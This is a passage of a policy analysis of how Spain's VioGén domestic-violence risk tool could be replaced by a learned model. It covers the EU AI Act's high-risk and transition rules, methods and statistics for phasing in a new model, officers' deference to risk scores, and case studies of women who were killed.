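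A learned model almost certainly qualifies as an AI system under the EU's AI Act, because an algorithm works out its rule from past cases. The legal difference therefore lies in how the agency obtained the rule, even if the rule has the same form as before. Nearest centroid, for instance, can produce a weighted sum with a cut-off, just like the old form. The Commission's separate 2025 guidelines on the definition treat some uses of linear and logistic regression as basic data processing, outside the Act. However, that passage concerns methods for speeding up optimisation, so it would be a weak basis for exempting a model that predicts assaults.

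### High-risk or banned?

Annex III has one entry for tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime and another for tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending. The European Commission sets three conditions for the first entry: the tool is for law enforcement, it assesses a person rather than a place, and the risk is of a future crime. VioGén's use meets all three. A European version of COMPAS would come under the second entry.

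The Act lets the maker of a listed system opt out of the high-risk class if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as checking whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk form. The maker can't opt out if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate them. In the Commission's view, domestic violence risk tools do this. Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't remove a system from the class either, so VioGén would still be high-risk even though officers can raise the risk level it assigns. The Commission is concerned that police may rely too heavily on a score that is too low and withhold protection from a woman who needs it.

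Article 5 goes further and bans AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with no exemption for older systems. *Herramientas de predicción criminal y su impacto en nuestro proceso penal* (Cueto Santa Eugenia, 2025) connects the ban with the presumption of innocence, since it stops the authorities from judging people on conduct that a system has only predicted.

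The ban does not cover a tool that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. The Commission's examples of permitted but high-risk tools are used for detained suspects, prisoners, parole decisions and criminal courts, in each case after an arrest or a conviction.

What matters most is therefore the situation in which officials use a formula. Dressel and Farid's shortest formula needed only age and previous convictions. By the Commission's reasoning, a court could apply it to a convicted defendant, but the police could not run it on a list of residents to pick out future offenders. (The draft is confusing about tools that use nothing but a criminal record. It first excludes them from the high-risk entry, then treats any one of the entry's alternatives as enough to qualify.)

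VioGén estimates the danger to the woman, but it relies partly on the man's record, and judges can use the result when deciding whether to detain him. It therefore comes close to predicting his offending as well. A complaint about a specific assault will usually supply the facts that keep this use outside the ban. The ministry would have a weaker legal case if officials used the score against a man when the complaint had produced no reasonable suspicion.

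### The exemption for systems already in use

Under Article 111, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the high-risk duties apply to a system that was in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

The postponement moved the first date but not the second, so a public authority can now keep an old system without complying for at most two years and eight months, down from four years. The Commission's May draft gives the cut-off for existing systems as 2 August 2026, a date the July amendment later replaced.

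The Act doesn't specify what counts as a significant change in design for a police tool. A recital equates it in substance with a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker did not plan for in its first conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The definition is awkward to apply to an exempt system, which has never had a conformity assessment. For banks' credit scoring, the European Commission points to the definition of a material change in existing banking rules, but the police have no equivalent.

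The deadline also gives an agency close to it a reason to hurry when it should be checking who would lose protection, which the legislators may not have intended. If the Spanish police began using a learned model in November 2027, it would count as an existing system and be exempt until August 2030. If they spent two more months auditing it, all the duties would apply at launch.

### What the agency must do

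The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For VioGén, the Interior Ministry would probably be the provider and the police forces the deployers. Baker McKenzie's *European Commission publishes draft guidance on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists the main areas the duties cover, from risk management to monitoring after launch. The table shows the duties that most affect a replacement.

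| Duty | Who | What it would mean for VioGén |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Identify likely harms, such as missed victims and needless detention, reduce them, and test the system against measures chosen in advance |
| Data quality | Provider | Use relevant and representative data, and check them for bias |
| Logging | Both | Record automatically how the system operates, and keep the logs for at least six months |
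| Human oversight | Both | Design the system so that officers can understand and override it, and assign trained people to do so |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Deployer | Before first use, describe who could be harmed and how, and what the police would do about it |
| Registration | Both | Enter the system and its use in an EU database, in a section closed to the public because the system is for policing |

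Data quality would be the hardest of these duties for VioGén to meet, because even a large and tidy set of complaints can misrepresent the risk to women who don't go back to the police. The duty also covers more data for a learned model: training, validation and test data, rather than only the test data for a system that involves no training.

The amended Act makes part of the audit easier by letting a provider process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data would not suffice. The provider must protect the data, delete them afterwards and not share them with other parties. The ban on sharing could obstruct an outside audit, because the ministry could not use this provision to give such records to an organisation like Eticas, though it could still publish counts by group.

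Keeping logs for the minimum six months would not be enough to evaluate the model, because an agency that then deleted them could not match all of the system's outputs with outcomes from a year's follow-up.

The police could also complete the impact assessment without calculating how many victims the old score and the new model each miss in every group. Deployers can reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire to simplify the work. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently call for an outside assessment body, so the ministry could certify its own model.

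A European agency, such as a prison service, that bought a high-risk tool and substantially modified it would become the provider of the new version and take on a provider's duties. The original maker would have to supply technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. This would be a considerable change for a company that keeps its formula secret, as the maker of COMPAS does.

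### Three versions of VioGén

The table shows how these rules apply to the VioGén form in use since 2025, to the same form with new weights, and to a learned model. The middle column assumes that the version is an AI system and its design does not change significantly after the cut-off.

| Version | Is it an AI system? | In service before 2 December 2027 | Introduced later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Doubtful | Exempt until 2 August 2030 | Does not arise |
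| Reweighted | Doubtful if analysts set the weights, likely if an algorithm fits them | Exempt until 2 August 2030 | Duties apply at launch if the change is significant |
| Replaced by a learned model | Almost certainly | Exempt until 2 August 2030 | Duties apply at launch |

If the unchanged form is not an AI system, the Act's requirements, including the 2030 deadline, don't apply to it, and the ministry could use it indefinitely without an exemption. A learned model introduced after the cut-off would then be a new system rather than a change to an old one, so nobody would need to decide whether the change was significant.

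Reweighting is the least certain case. Correcting one mistyped weight is hardly a new design, but refitting the weights for all 35 questions could change the risk levels of thousands of women, even though officers would see the same form. If the ministry sets new weights after December 2027, the safest course is to treat them as a significant change whenever they move many women between levels, and to document how many.

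González-Prieto and colleagues proposed switching gradually, by increasing the learned model's mixing weight, μ, in small steps. However, the legal position changes at the first step above 0, when the learned model begins to affect women's risk levels. The European Commission assesses linked AI components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision. By that reasoning, the blend is equally a high-risk system whether the learned model's weight is 0.1 or 0.9. Later steps need not each count as a new modification, as long as the ministry includes the whole schedule in its first conformity assessment.

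At μ = 0, the model can run in the background while police act only on the old level. In the Commission's view, a bank has not yet put a change to an approved internal model into service if it is only testing the change in a non-live environment. The Commission's draft applies this only to banks, but the same reasoning fits a police model whose output nobody acts on. The Act separately allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before launch, under a testing plan.

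### Does the exemption reward a worse score?

An agency that keeps a weak score can avoid the Act's duties until 2030, or permanently if the score isn't an AI system. An agency that tries to improve on the score has to assemble data, documents and an impact assessment. The old form may be no safer, since VPR5.0 does only slightly better than chance and there are signs that VioGén underestimates the danger to foreign-born women. Neither problem would trigger the duties for an unchanged form, because Article 111 depends on whether the design has changed, not on how well the form performs.

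There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. The European Parliament and Council wanted to give providers enough time and to clarify the rules for systems already in service. If every existing tool had to comply on the same day, before the standards were available, some agencies might switch theirs off without a better replacement. Women assessed by VioGén could then lose the reviews and protection tied to their risk level.

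Staff may have learned where an old score fails, and researchers have measured some of its errors, but a new model has no such record. Asking for more evidence when an agency replaces a score is sensible, because the agency is then choosing who will bear the new errors. A careful agency would do most of the required work anyway, and data protection and discrimination law apply to the old score until it is replaced.

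These arguments justify a delay, and Article 111 gives public authorities one with a fixed end. They don't justify permanently treating two weighted sums differently because an algorithm produced one and analysts produced the other. Spain could remove most of that difference itself by auditing the old form and the new model to the same standard and publishing both results, so that it would have to justify keeping the old score as well as replacing it.

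### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its rules depend on which government runs the tool and what the tool is for.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. They had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't meet these requirements, unless a senior official granted a waiver. Unlike Article 111, the memorandum made no general exception for systems already in use. But it binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to Wisconsin's prison service or a county court that uses COMPAS.

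Congress had already set a stricter rule for one tool, the risk assessment system that the First Step Act of 2018 created for federal prisons. The Act requires the Attorney General to review and validate the system every year, whether or not anyone has changed it. The review must check calibration by looking for unwarranted disparities in reoffending between demographic groups whose members received the same classification.

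Some US states have rules for tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. California's SB 36, passed in 2019, required pretrial services agencies to validate their tools by July 2021 and at least every three years thereafter, and to publish information about how the tools weight their inputs. Idaho passed a law the same year that lets the public inspect the records used to build and validate a pretrial tool. Courts decide how far defendants can use such records to challenge a score.

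The California and Idaho laws apply to a tool because of its purpose, so a county there has the same basic duties whether it keeps a hand-weighted form or adopts a learned model. This removes the legal advantage of keeping an old score. But both laws cover only pretrial tools, so a state that copied them would not cover COMPAS as Wisconsin's prison and probation staff use it.

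## Phasing in the new model beside the old one

An agency can test and audit a learned model on past cases, but in all of those cases the police acted on the old score. The agency can only learn the effect of acting on the new model's risk levels from live cases, where a mistake can leave a woman without protection. How the agency makes the change determines how many women a bad model could harm and how soon anyone would notice. The table lists four ways to phase in the new model.

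| Method | Level the police act on during the change | Use in VioGén |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The old one, while the software records the new one | None confirmed |
| Adding a second scale | The old one, unless the new scale raises it | H-scale, since 2019 |
| Mixing the predictions | The old one, the new one or one in between, chosen by chance | Proposed in 2021 |
| Switching on a set date | The old one until that date, the new one afterwards | VioGén 2, in 2025 |

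### Shadow running

In shadow running, the software calculates both the old and the new risk level for every new case, but officers see and act on only the old one. After a follow-up period, the agency compares both levels with what happened. This costs little and doesn't reduce anyone's protection. It can reveal faults that a test on old files would miss, such as answers that reach the model in the wrong format. It also shows how often the two instruments disagree, how many women would move down a level and how much work the new levels would create.

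Shadow records are better evidence for some changes than for others, as these invented results show.

| Old level | New model's level | Women | New assault within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 5,000 | 400 (8%) |
| Low | High | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| High | High | 250 | 50 (20%) |
| High | Low | 150 | 15 (10%) |

The 6,000 women whose old level was low all had roughly the same protection, so the gap between 8% and 20% is good evidence that the model finds danger the old score missed. (Officers may have raised some levels themselves, and the agency would have to compare those cases separately.) The 150 women whom the model would move from high to low are harder to judge, because their high-level protection may be why only 10% of them suffered a new assault. Shadow running can therefore support raising a woman's level but can't show that lowering it is safe. It also doesn't show how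 many assaults more protection would prevent, even among the women at higher risk.

The shadow period also raises an ethical problem. In the example, the software would have flagged 200 women before they were attacked, and nobody would have acted on the warnings. González-Prieto and colleagues argue that police can't choose to do nothing when they suspect danger. An agency can reply that an untested model's output isn't yet a reason for suspicion, but this gets less convincing as the results come in. The agency should therefore decide before it starts how long the shadow period will last and what result would end it early.

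### Adding a second scale

VioGén's designers kept the old form and its weights when they added the H-scale in 2019. After an officer completes VPR5.0, the software calculates a risk level for any new violence. It then applies the H-scale to the same answers to assess the risk of homicide, and can adjust the level before producing a single report. The designers call the combination VPR5.0-H.

The H-scale can raise a case's risk level but not lower it. According to the Interior Ministry's manual for officers, *Guía de procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), the scale checks cases that the main form has rated not appreciated, low or medium. It moves those with signs of lethal risk up to medium or high. It doesn't check cases already rated high or extreme, so a low homicide score can't bring them down. Officers can correct the result, but only upwards.

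López-Ossorio and colleagues don't publish the exact rule for which cases move and how far. The H-scale rated 44% of their validation sample medium or high. If the software moved all such cases to at least medium, the share of active cases at medium would have grown much larger, but it was 10% at the end of 2018, 2019 and 2020. The share at high risk rose from 0.4% to 0.7%. Most active cases have a level from the follow-up form, so these figures understate the effect on new complaints. They still suggest that the software raises only some of the cases that the H-scale flags, or that the increase doesn't last long.

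More recent figures from the region of Navarre support the same conclusion. VioGén marks a case as being of "special relevance" if a particular combination of answers indicates a risk of very serious or lethal violence. In February 2025, 1,025 of Navarre's 1,956 active cases had this mark, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory. Only 384 cases were at medium or high risk, so at least 641 of the marked cases were at low or "not appreciated" risk. Some of the marks may date from earlier assessments. Even so, a warning on more than half of all active cases doesn't help an officer decide whom to visit first.

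The 2025 protocol makes it harder for the follow-up form, the VPER, to cancel an increase in the risk level straight away. In medium- and high-risk cases of special relevance, police must now wait at least seven days after the first assessment before completing a VPER. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025) explains that this prevents a sharp fall in the level during a critical period and gives a judge time to order a forensic assessment.

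An agency could add a learned model in the same way. The old level would be the minimum, so no woman would lose protection because of the new model, and the agency could remove the model without rebuilding anything. But the agency would also keep every false alarm from the old score and add new ones. The ministry was cautious even about the H-scale, warning in its manual that homicide is difficult to estimate, despite satisfactory validation results, and promising to monitor and adjust the scale.

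### A switch on a set date

In 2023, the officials in charge of VioGén concluded that its computer platform could not take any more modifications. They had a new one built, VioGén 2, which police tested in several stations for seven months. The order approving it and the accompanying rules, known as Protocol 2025, is dated 15 January 2025 and took effect on 30 June. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, notes that the announcement followed the Times's investigation, which found dozens of women who were murdered after VioGén had rated them at no risk or low risk. Spanish officials said they had planned the update long before.

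VioGén 2 doesn't include a learned model. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad states in its order that the system contains no machine learning and does not adapt its criteria or change its cut-offs as it operates. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues note in a conference poster that the forms it replaced weren't AI either. Research on learned models continues outside the system. For example, *Análisis predictivo con machine learning sobre la base de datos VioGén* (Valladares Rodríguez, 2025) proposes a university project to predict serious violence from VioGén's data.

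The new forms have more indicators. When officials presented the system in Melilla, the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática said the forms also have "a better calibration of the algorithms". The ministry says these changes reduce the risk of error but does not say by how much. The platform also exchanges data with twelve other systems, including prison and court records, the tracking devices that some aggressors wear, and the separate systems of Catalonia and the Basque Country.

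Protocol 2025 abolishes the "not appreciated" level, which was supposed to mean the same risk as in the general population. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad explains that the label could be misleading, because some women who received it later suffered serious attacks. The lowest level is now "low", which means the risk of an average woman among known victims.

Under the protocol, police must reassess a low-level case within 60 days if a court measure, such as a restraining order, is in force, and within 90 days if not. The table shows the effect on women now at the low level.

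| Level under the old protocol | With a court measure | Without a court measure |
|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | From 90 days to 60 | 90 days, as before |
| Low | 60 days, as before | From 60 days to 90 |

Some women therefore get more frequent reviews and others less frequent ones. A woman whom VioGén used to rate "not appreciated" and who has no court order has a new label but the same review deadline. Her case is now harder to close. Under the 2020 manual, police could close a "not appreciated" case without contacting the woman again. They must now contact her at least once and reassess her risk after the court's first decision before closing it.

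Cases with a more serious recent history now go through a supervised period of at least three months before police close them. These include cases that were at medium risk or above in the past three months, and cases of special relevance in the past year.

The overall distribution of cases has barely changed. The Star reports that about 85% of active cases were in the bottom levels in November 2024, before the switch. In October 2025, 85% were at the low level. Many women may still have moved to a different level, but finding out how many would require scoring the same cases with both forms.

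Evaluating the switch is difficult because so much changed at once. If the rate of recorded repeat violence rises or falls after June 2025, the cause could be the new questions, the new weights, the different review dates or the linked databases. The databases alone could raise the recorded rate by bringing in incidents that police would previously have missed. But a switch has practical advantages, since officers learn one set of rules and every woman assessed on the same day gets the same treatment.

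The seven-month test could have provided better evidence if the ministry had picked the stations at random and had officers there act on the new risk levels. It could then have compared repeat violence in the areas those stations cover with repeat violence in the rest of the country. The official announcements don't say how the ministry chose the stations or whether officers acted on the new risk levels, so the test may have been shadow running, a partial launch or only a check of the software.

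### Mixing the two predictions

González-Prieto and colleagues proposed a gradual change because they expected the police to be reluctant to adopt an untested method all at once. They number the levels 0 for No, 1 for Low and 2 for High. If f₀ is the old score's level for a case and f₁ the learned model's, the gap between them is ρ = f₁ − f₀, and the level the police receive is

f = f₀ + sign(ρ) × Binomial(|ρ|, μ)

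The software starts at the old level and tosses one coin for each level of difference between the two predictions. Each coin comes up heads with probability μ, and each head moves the case one level towards the learned model's prediction. The sign of ρ gives the direction. If the two predictions agree, the level stays the same.

If the old score rates a case No and the learned model rates it High, the software tosses two coins, each with probability μ of landing heads. At μ = 0.1, the case stays at No if both land tails (probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), becomes Low if exactly one lands heads (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18), and becomes High if both land heads (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

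| μ | Stays No | Becomes Low | Becomes High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.651 | 12.2% | 45.4% | 42.4% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 18% | 81% |

The blend therefore assigns levels at random, so two women with identical answers can get different levels. The average result, f₀ + μρ, changes smoothly as μ increases, but each woman gets a single random draw. When the instruments disagree most, the police are least likely to receive the learned model's prediction, and many women get a level that neither instrument produced.

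Without the lottery, the software would have to round the average to a whole level. A one-level disagreement would then have no effect until μ reached 0.5, when every such case would change at once.

The police would also need a way to turn the three classes back into VioGén's levels. In the version González-Prieto and colleagues used for the blend, "Low" covers both low and medium risk. For a woman with a restraining order, "Low" could therefore mean a review every 60 days or every 30.

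The proposed migration rule starts with a small μ, such as 0.1. The police then watch the statistics on repeat violence "for some time". If the results after a "prudent time" are better than under the old score, the police increase μ slightly and watch again. If the results get worse, the police go back to the last value that worked. If the results keep improving, μ eventually reaches 1 and the learned model replaces the old score.

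González-Prieto and colleagues also suggest choosing μ to fit a budget. In their example, the penalty τ, which expresses how much extra work a High case creates, is 0.85, and the police accept a 4% increase in the overload measure, from 0.14 to 0.1456. The largest μ within that limit is 0.651, which raises the "police protection" measure by 13%, from 1.31 to 1.485. They describe this as 13% more protection for 4% more resources.

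Those percentages overstate what the example shows. Overload counts only unnecessary work, so a 4% rise in overload isn't a 4% rise in police costs, and a random rule can score well on the protection measure. The starting value of 1.31 differs from the 1.28 in the main test. The 1.485 is higher than the 1.45 that a learned model with the same settings scored on its own in the main test, although protection is supposed to increase with μ. If τ is 5 or more, as VioGén's review deadlines suggest, the police would probably reach their limit at a smaller μ.

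A more basic objection to using μ for budgeting is that stopping at 0.651 would leave it to chance which women are chosen, for as long as the budget stayed the same. If the police can afford to act on only some of the learned model's High ratings, they should choose the women it ranks as most at risk.

### Would the migration rule notice a bad model?

González-Prieto and colleagues expect their rule to detect any loss of effectiveness quickly. An example with assumed numbers suggests otherwise. Suppose that:

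- 15% of women suffer another recorded assault within a year under the old score.
- The two instruments disagree on 30% of cases, always by one level.
- Acting on the new level in those cases cuts the rate from 15% to 12%.

At μ = 0.1, only a tenth of the disagreeing cases get the new level. The overall rate therefore falls by 0.3 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.09 percentage points, from 15% to 14.91%. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each of two periods is

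n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two periods. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. With these rates, n is about 2.46 million cases per period. The VioGén data that González-Prieto and colleagues used cover 44,463 new cases in a year, so each period would take about 55 years.

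The police would not wait that long. If they compared one year under the old score with one year at μ = 0.1, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two rates by about 0.24 points, far more than the 0.09 they were looking for. The rule would allow an increase in μ if the recorded rate fell, which would happen about 65% of the time. It would happen 50% of the time if the new model had no effect, and 35% of the time if the model increased repeat assaults by three points instead of reducing them.

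Those figures assume nothing else changes between the two years. If women or their neighbours reported 2% more of the repeat assaults, the recorded rate would rise from 15% to 15.3%, more than three times the effect the police were trying to measure.

The agency can get far more information from the same lottery by recording each draw. It would then set aside the 70% of cases in which the instruments agree, because the draw makes no difference to them. Among the rest, it would compare the women who got the new level with those who kept the old one. Chance decided which group each woman joined, and both groups went through the same year, so changes in reporting or police staffing affect them equally. With a tenth of the women in one group and nine tenths in the other, the number of disagreeing cases needed is

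N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.15 × 0.85 / 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.1] / 0.03²

This gives about 10,400 disagreements, or 11,600 with a slightly more cautious version of the formula. To find 10,400, police would need about 35,000 new cases, which would take nine or ten months to collect, plus the year of follow-up.

| μ | Cases per period, comparing overall rates with the old score | Disagreeing cases needed, comparing recorded draws |
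|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,460,000 | 10,400 |
| 0.2 | 614,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.5 | 97,000 | 4,100 |
| 1 | 24,000 | Impossible, because no case keeps the old level |

A larger μ makes both comparisons easier, but the migration rule calls for small steps. Raising μ from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the overall rate by only another 0.09 points, so each step has the same problem as the first.

The result depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If the new level reduced repeat assaults from 15% to 14%, the agency would need about 105,000 disagreeing cases, or eight years of new complaints. Two-level disagreements also provide little evidence at μ = 0.1, because only one in a hundred women with such a disagreement gets the full change. Homicide is much too rare to test this way.

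The agency should also draw once for each case, keep the result, and use it for both the VPR and the follow-up form, the VPER. Under Protocol 2025, police must complete the first VPER within 15 days of the first assessment in medium-, high- and extreme-risk cases. If the lottery affected only the VPR, the VPER could erase the difference within about two weeks, and a three-point drop over a year would be implausible. If the software instead made a new draw at each monthly review, a woman with a one-level disagreement would have a 72% chance of getting the new level at least once in a year, even at μ = 0.1.

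It should also analyse increases and decreases in risk level separately. Suppose the learned model raises the level for 20% of women and lowers it for 10%. The rate of new assaults might fall from 15% to 9% among women whose level was raised and increase from 15% to 18% among those whose level was lowered. The average over the disagreeing cases would still fall from 15% to 12%, as in the example, even though the women who lost protection suffered more violence.

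### Letting chance decide who is protected

The case against a lottery is that police owe similar protection to women in similar danger. If a woman were attacked after a draw lowered her level, she would be right to ask why, and an officer could not point to anything in her situation to explain it. Medical trials have a similar problem, but their participants usually consent, and a woman who has just reported an assault is in a poor position to consent freely.

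A lottery is easier to defend when the agency doesn't know which level is better, because nobody then receives treatment that the police know to be worse. The alternatives also create arbitrary differences. If the change happens on a set date, a woman who reports an assault the day before gets different treatment from one who reports it the day after. If it happens station by station, her treatment depends on where she lives.

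Caution can also do harm. At 44,463 cases a year, the two instruments in the example would assign different levels to about 13,300 women. At μ = 0.1, about 1,330 of them would get the new level. If the model raised their rate of new assaults by three percentage points, about 40 more women would be attacked each year, compared with 400 if the police had switched completely. But if the model lowered the rate by three points, keeping the other 12,000 women on the old level would fail to prevent about 360 attacks a year.

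Police can't leave a control group unprotected, but the lottery in the formula that González-Prieto and colleagues proposed creates a fair comparison between two levels of protection. They present the formula only as a way to smooth the transition and don't propose to analyse the draws. Without that analysis, women would bear the unfairness of a lottery and the police would learn almost nothing from it. If an agency uses a lottery, it should record every draw, have people outside the project check the results as they come in, and stop as soon as one group is clearly doing worse.

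### Raising levels only

Much of the objection disappears if a draw can only increase protection. The formula becomes

f = f₀ + Binomial(max(ρ, 0), μ)

If the learned model rates a woman below the old score, she now keeps her old level. If it rates her higher, a random draw decides whether she gets more protection than her old level provides. When the police can't give everyone this extra protection at first, a lottery among women with the same rating is a reasonable way to share it, and it shows whether the extra protection works. At μ = 1, every woman gets the higher of the two levels. VioGén already does something close to this with the H-scale, but it had no period of random draws that could have measured the effect.

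Upward-only changes can still harm women indirectly. If the model raised 15% of Spain's roughly 105,000 active cases from low to medium risk, police would have to review those cases every 30 days instead of every 60, adding about 94,000 reviews a year. Without more staff, they would have less time for women already at high risk. At μ = 0.1, the increase would be about 9,400 reviews, so the agency could see the effect on workloads before going further.

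Raising women's risk levels doesn't show whether lowering them is safe. An agency that tested only increases before switching fully to the learned model would introduce every reduction untested and all at once. It could keep the old level as a permanent minimum and pay for the extra work. Otherwise, it would have to test reductions separately, starting with small ones such as medium to low, while keeping the higher level's more frequent reviews. The reductions would then affect other protection measures first, and officers would still see each woman often enough to notice new danger.

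### Loosening supervision in stages

An agency could also let the new system make every decision from the start, while people gradually check fewer of them. Suppose an AI prescribed mild skin treatments. A doctor might approve all prescriptions before they took effect for the first 100 patients, review them afterwards for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample.

Fixed thresholds like these are more definite than a "prudent time", but they can easily be too low. If the AI made a dangerous choice for one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case among the first 100 patients, and an 8% chance of seeing none among the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for mild skin treatments, and a doctor who reads the file can often recognise a bad prescription at once.

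A police officer can't check a risk level in the same way, because only later events show whether it was too low. Among 500 new VioGén cases, the two instruments in the example would disagree on about 150, and roughly 22 of the women in those cases would suffer another recorded assault within a year. That is too few to show which instrument was better, and most of the results would arrive long after the 500th case. A threshold for VioGén would have to count women whose follow-up is complete.

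Early human review would still help find obvious mistakes. Before any change took effect, experienced officers could read the files of the first few hundred women whose risk level the learned model would change, and look for misread answers or danger signs the model missed. The agency could then begin the recorded draws, and increase μ only after enough of the women in them had been followed for a year.

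## Keeping a person in charge of the decision

A new model can be more accurate than the old score and still make no difference if officials ignore the risk levels it assigns. But if they always accept those levels, they pass on every mistake the model makes. Most agencies leave the final decision to a person, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but neither ensures that this person corrects more mistakes than they add.

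### The 95% figure

Police officers using VioGén can raise the risk level it proposes but not lower it, and they reportedly leave it unchanged about 95% of the time. Critics conclude that the police have handed the decision to a computer.

The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. Eticas cites the study as Zurita Bayona (2014). *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) reports that police change about 5% of risk levels, but takes this number from Eticas. Spanish officials also gave the New York Times the 95% figure, as The Star reports, and may have had newer data. The only identifiable source is therefore older than the H-scale, VPR5.0 and the 2025 protocol.

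Eticas also writes that 95% of police officers chose not to alter the level. That is different from 95% of levels staying the same, which could happen even if every officer in Spain raised one level in twenty.

An officer who leaves a risk level unchanged may agree with it, defer to it despite doubts, or think it too high but be unable to lower it. Two hypothetical police stations with 1,000 cases each show how much a reader can miss by looking only at the share of levels left unchanged.

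| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer agrees with the level | 940 | 850 |
| Officer thinks it too high | 8 | 60 |
| Officer thinks it too low and raises it | 50 | 50 |
| Officer thinks it too low but leaves it | 2 | 40 |
| Levels left unchanged | 95% | 95% |

Officers at Station A raise the level in 50 of the 52 cases where they think it is too low, while officers at Station B raise it in 50 of 90. Both stations record 50 increases, but only Station B has a serious problem with officers deferring to the tool. Officers also fill in the form, so one who expects a low result could answer "yes" to a doubtful question and get a higher level without overriding the tool.

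There are still reasons to suspect that some officers defer to the software. Martínez Cristóbal, again relying on Eticas, says officers must write an extra report to justify disagreeing with it. A police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how the police and courts use VioGén's results.

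### Lobna Hemid and Lina

Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police near Madrid in January 2022, after he beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband spent the night in custody and was free the next day.

A few days later Hemid won a restraining order, but her family and friends say her husband largely ignored it and moved to within 500 metres of her home. Her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help and says he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after she went to the police, her husband killed her and then himself. The protocol at the time required police to review a low-risk case every 60 days, so her first review might not have been due yet.

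The officer could have raised the level but may have had little reason to. According to a police report, Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, told the New York Times that the police never interviewed them. An officer can correct a level only with information that isn't on the form, and collecting it takes time.

The BBC reported that a woman named Lina went to the police in Benalmádena in January 2025 because her former partner had been threatening her. VioGén rated her at medium risk, so an officer had to follow up within 30 days. A high-risk rating would have required a follow-up within a week. She asked a court in Málaga for a restraining order, and the judge refused. About three weeks later she died in a fire at her home. Police arrested her former partner, who had allegedly let himself in with his key.

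The judge in Lina's case could have granted the order regardless of VioGén's rating. Another judge at the Málaga court told the BBC that she treats the rating as one factor among several. She sometimes grants orders to women rated at low risk and sometimes finds no danger to women rated at high risk. But a judge can also repeat the software's mistake. AlgorithmWatch describes a 2018 case in which a mother in Castellón asked a court to stop her husband's visits to their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low, and seven months later the father killed both girls.

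The Interior Ministry defended VioGén's overall record to the New York Times, saying that only about 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system had been killed after an assessment and that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007, and the ministry called it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén had helped to reduce violence.

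The 0.03% figure is weak evidence, because killings would be a tiny share of cases under almost any system. The fall in repeat attacks is more relevant, but it has no comparison group and combines the software's effect with the effects of the patrols, court orders and follow-up calls. The ministry also objects to judging VioGén by the ratings of women who were later killed, since some were killed more than a year after their first assessment or by a different man. The objection is fair for the totals, but it doesn't apply to Hemid's case.

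### Two randomised trials

The best evidence on how officials use a risk score comes from American bail decisions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a weighted sum of nine facts, eight about the person's criminal history and one about their age. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violence. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

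Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. As Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, clerks calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The table uses interim counts for 1,891 people from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

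| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA favoured cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA favoured release | 15% | 11% |

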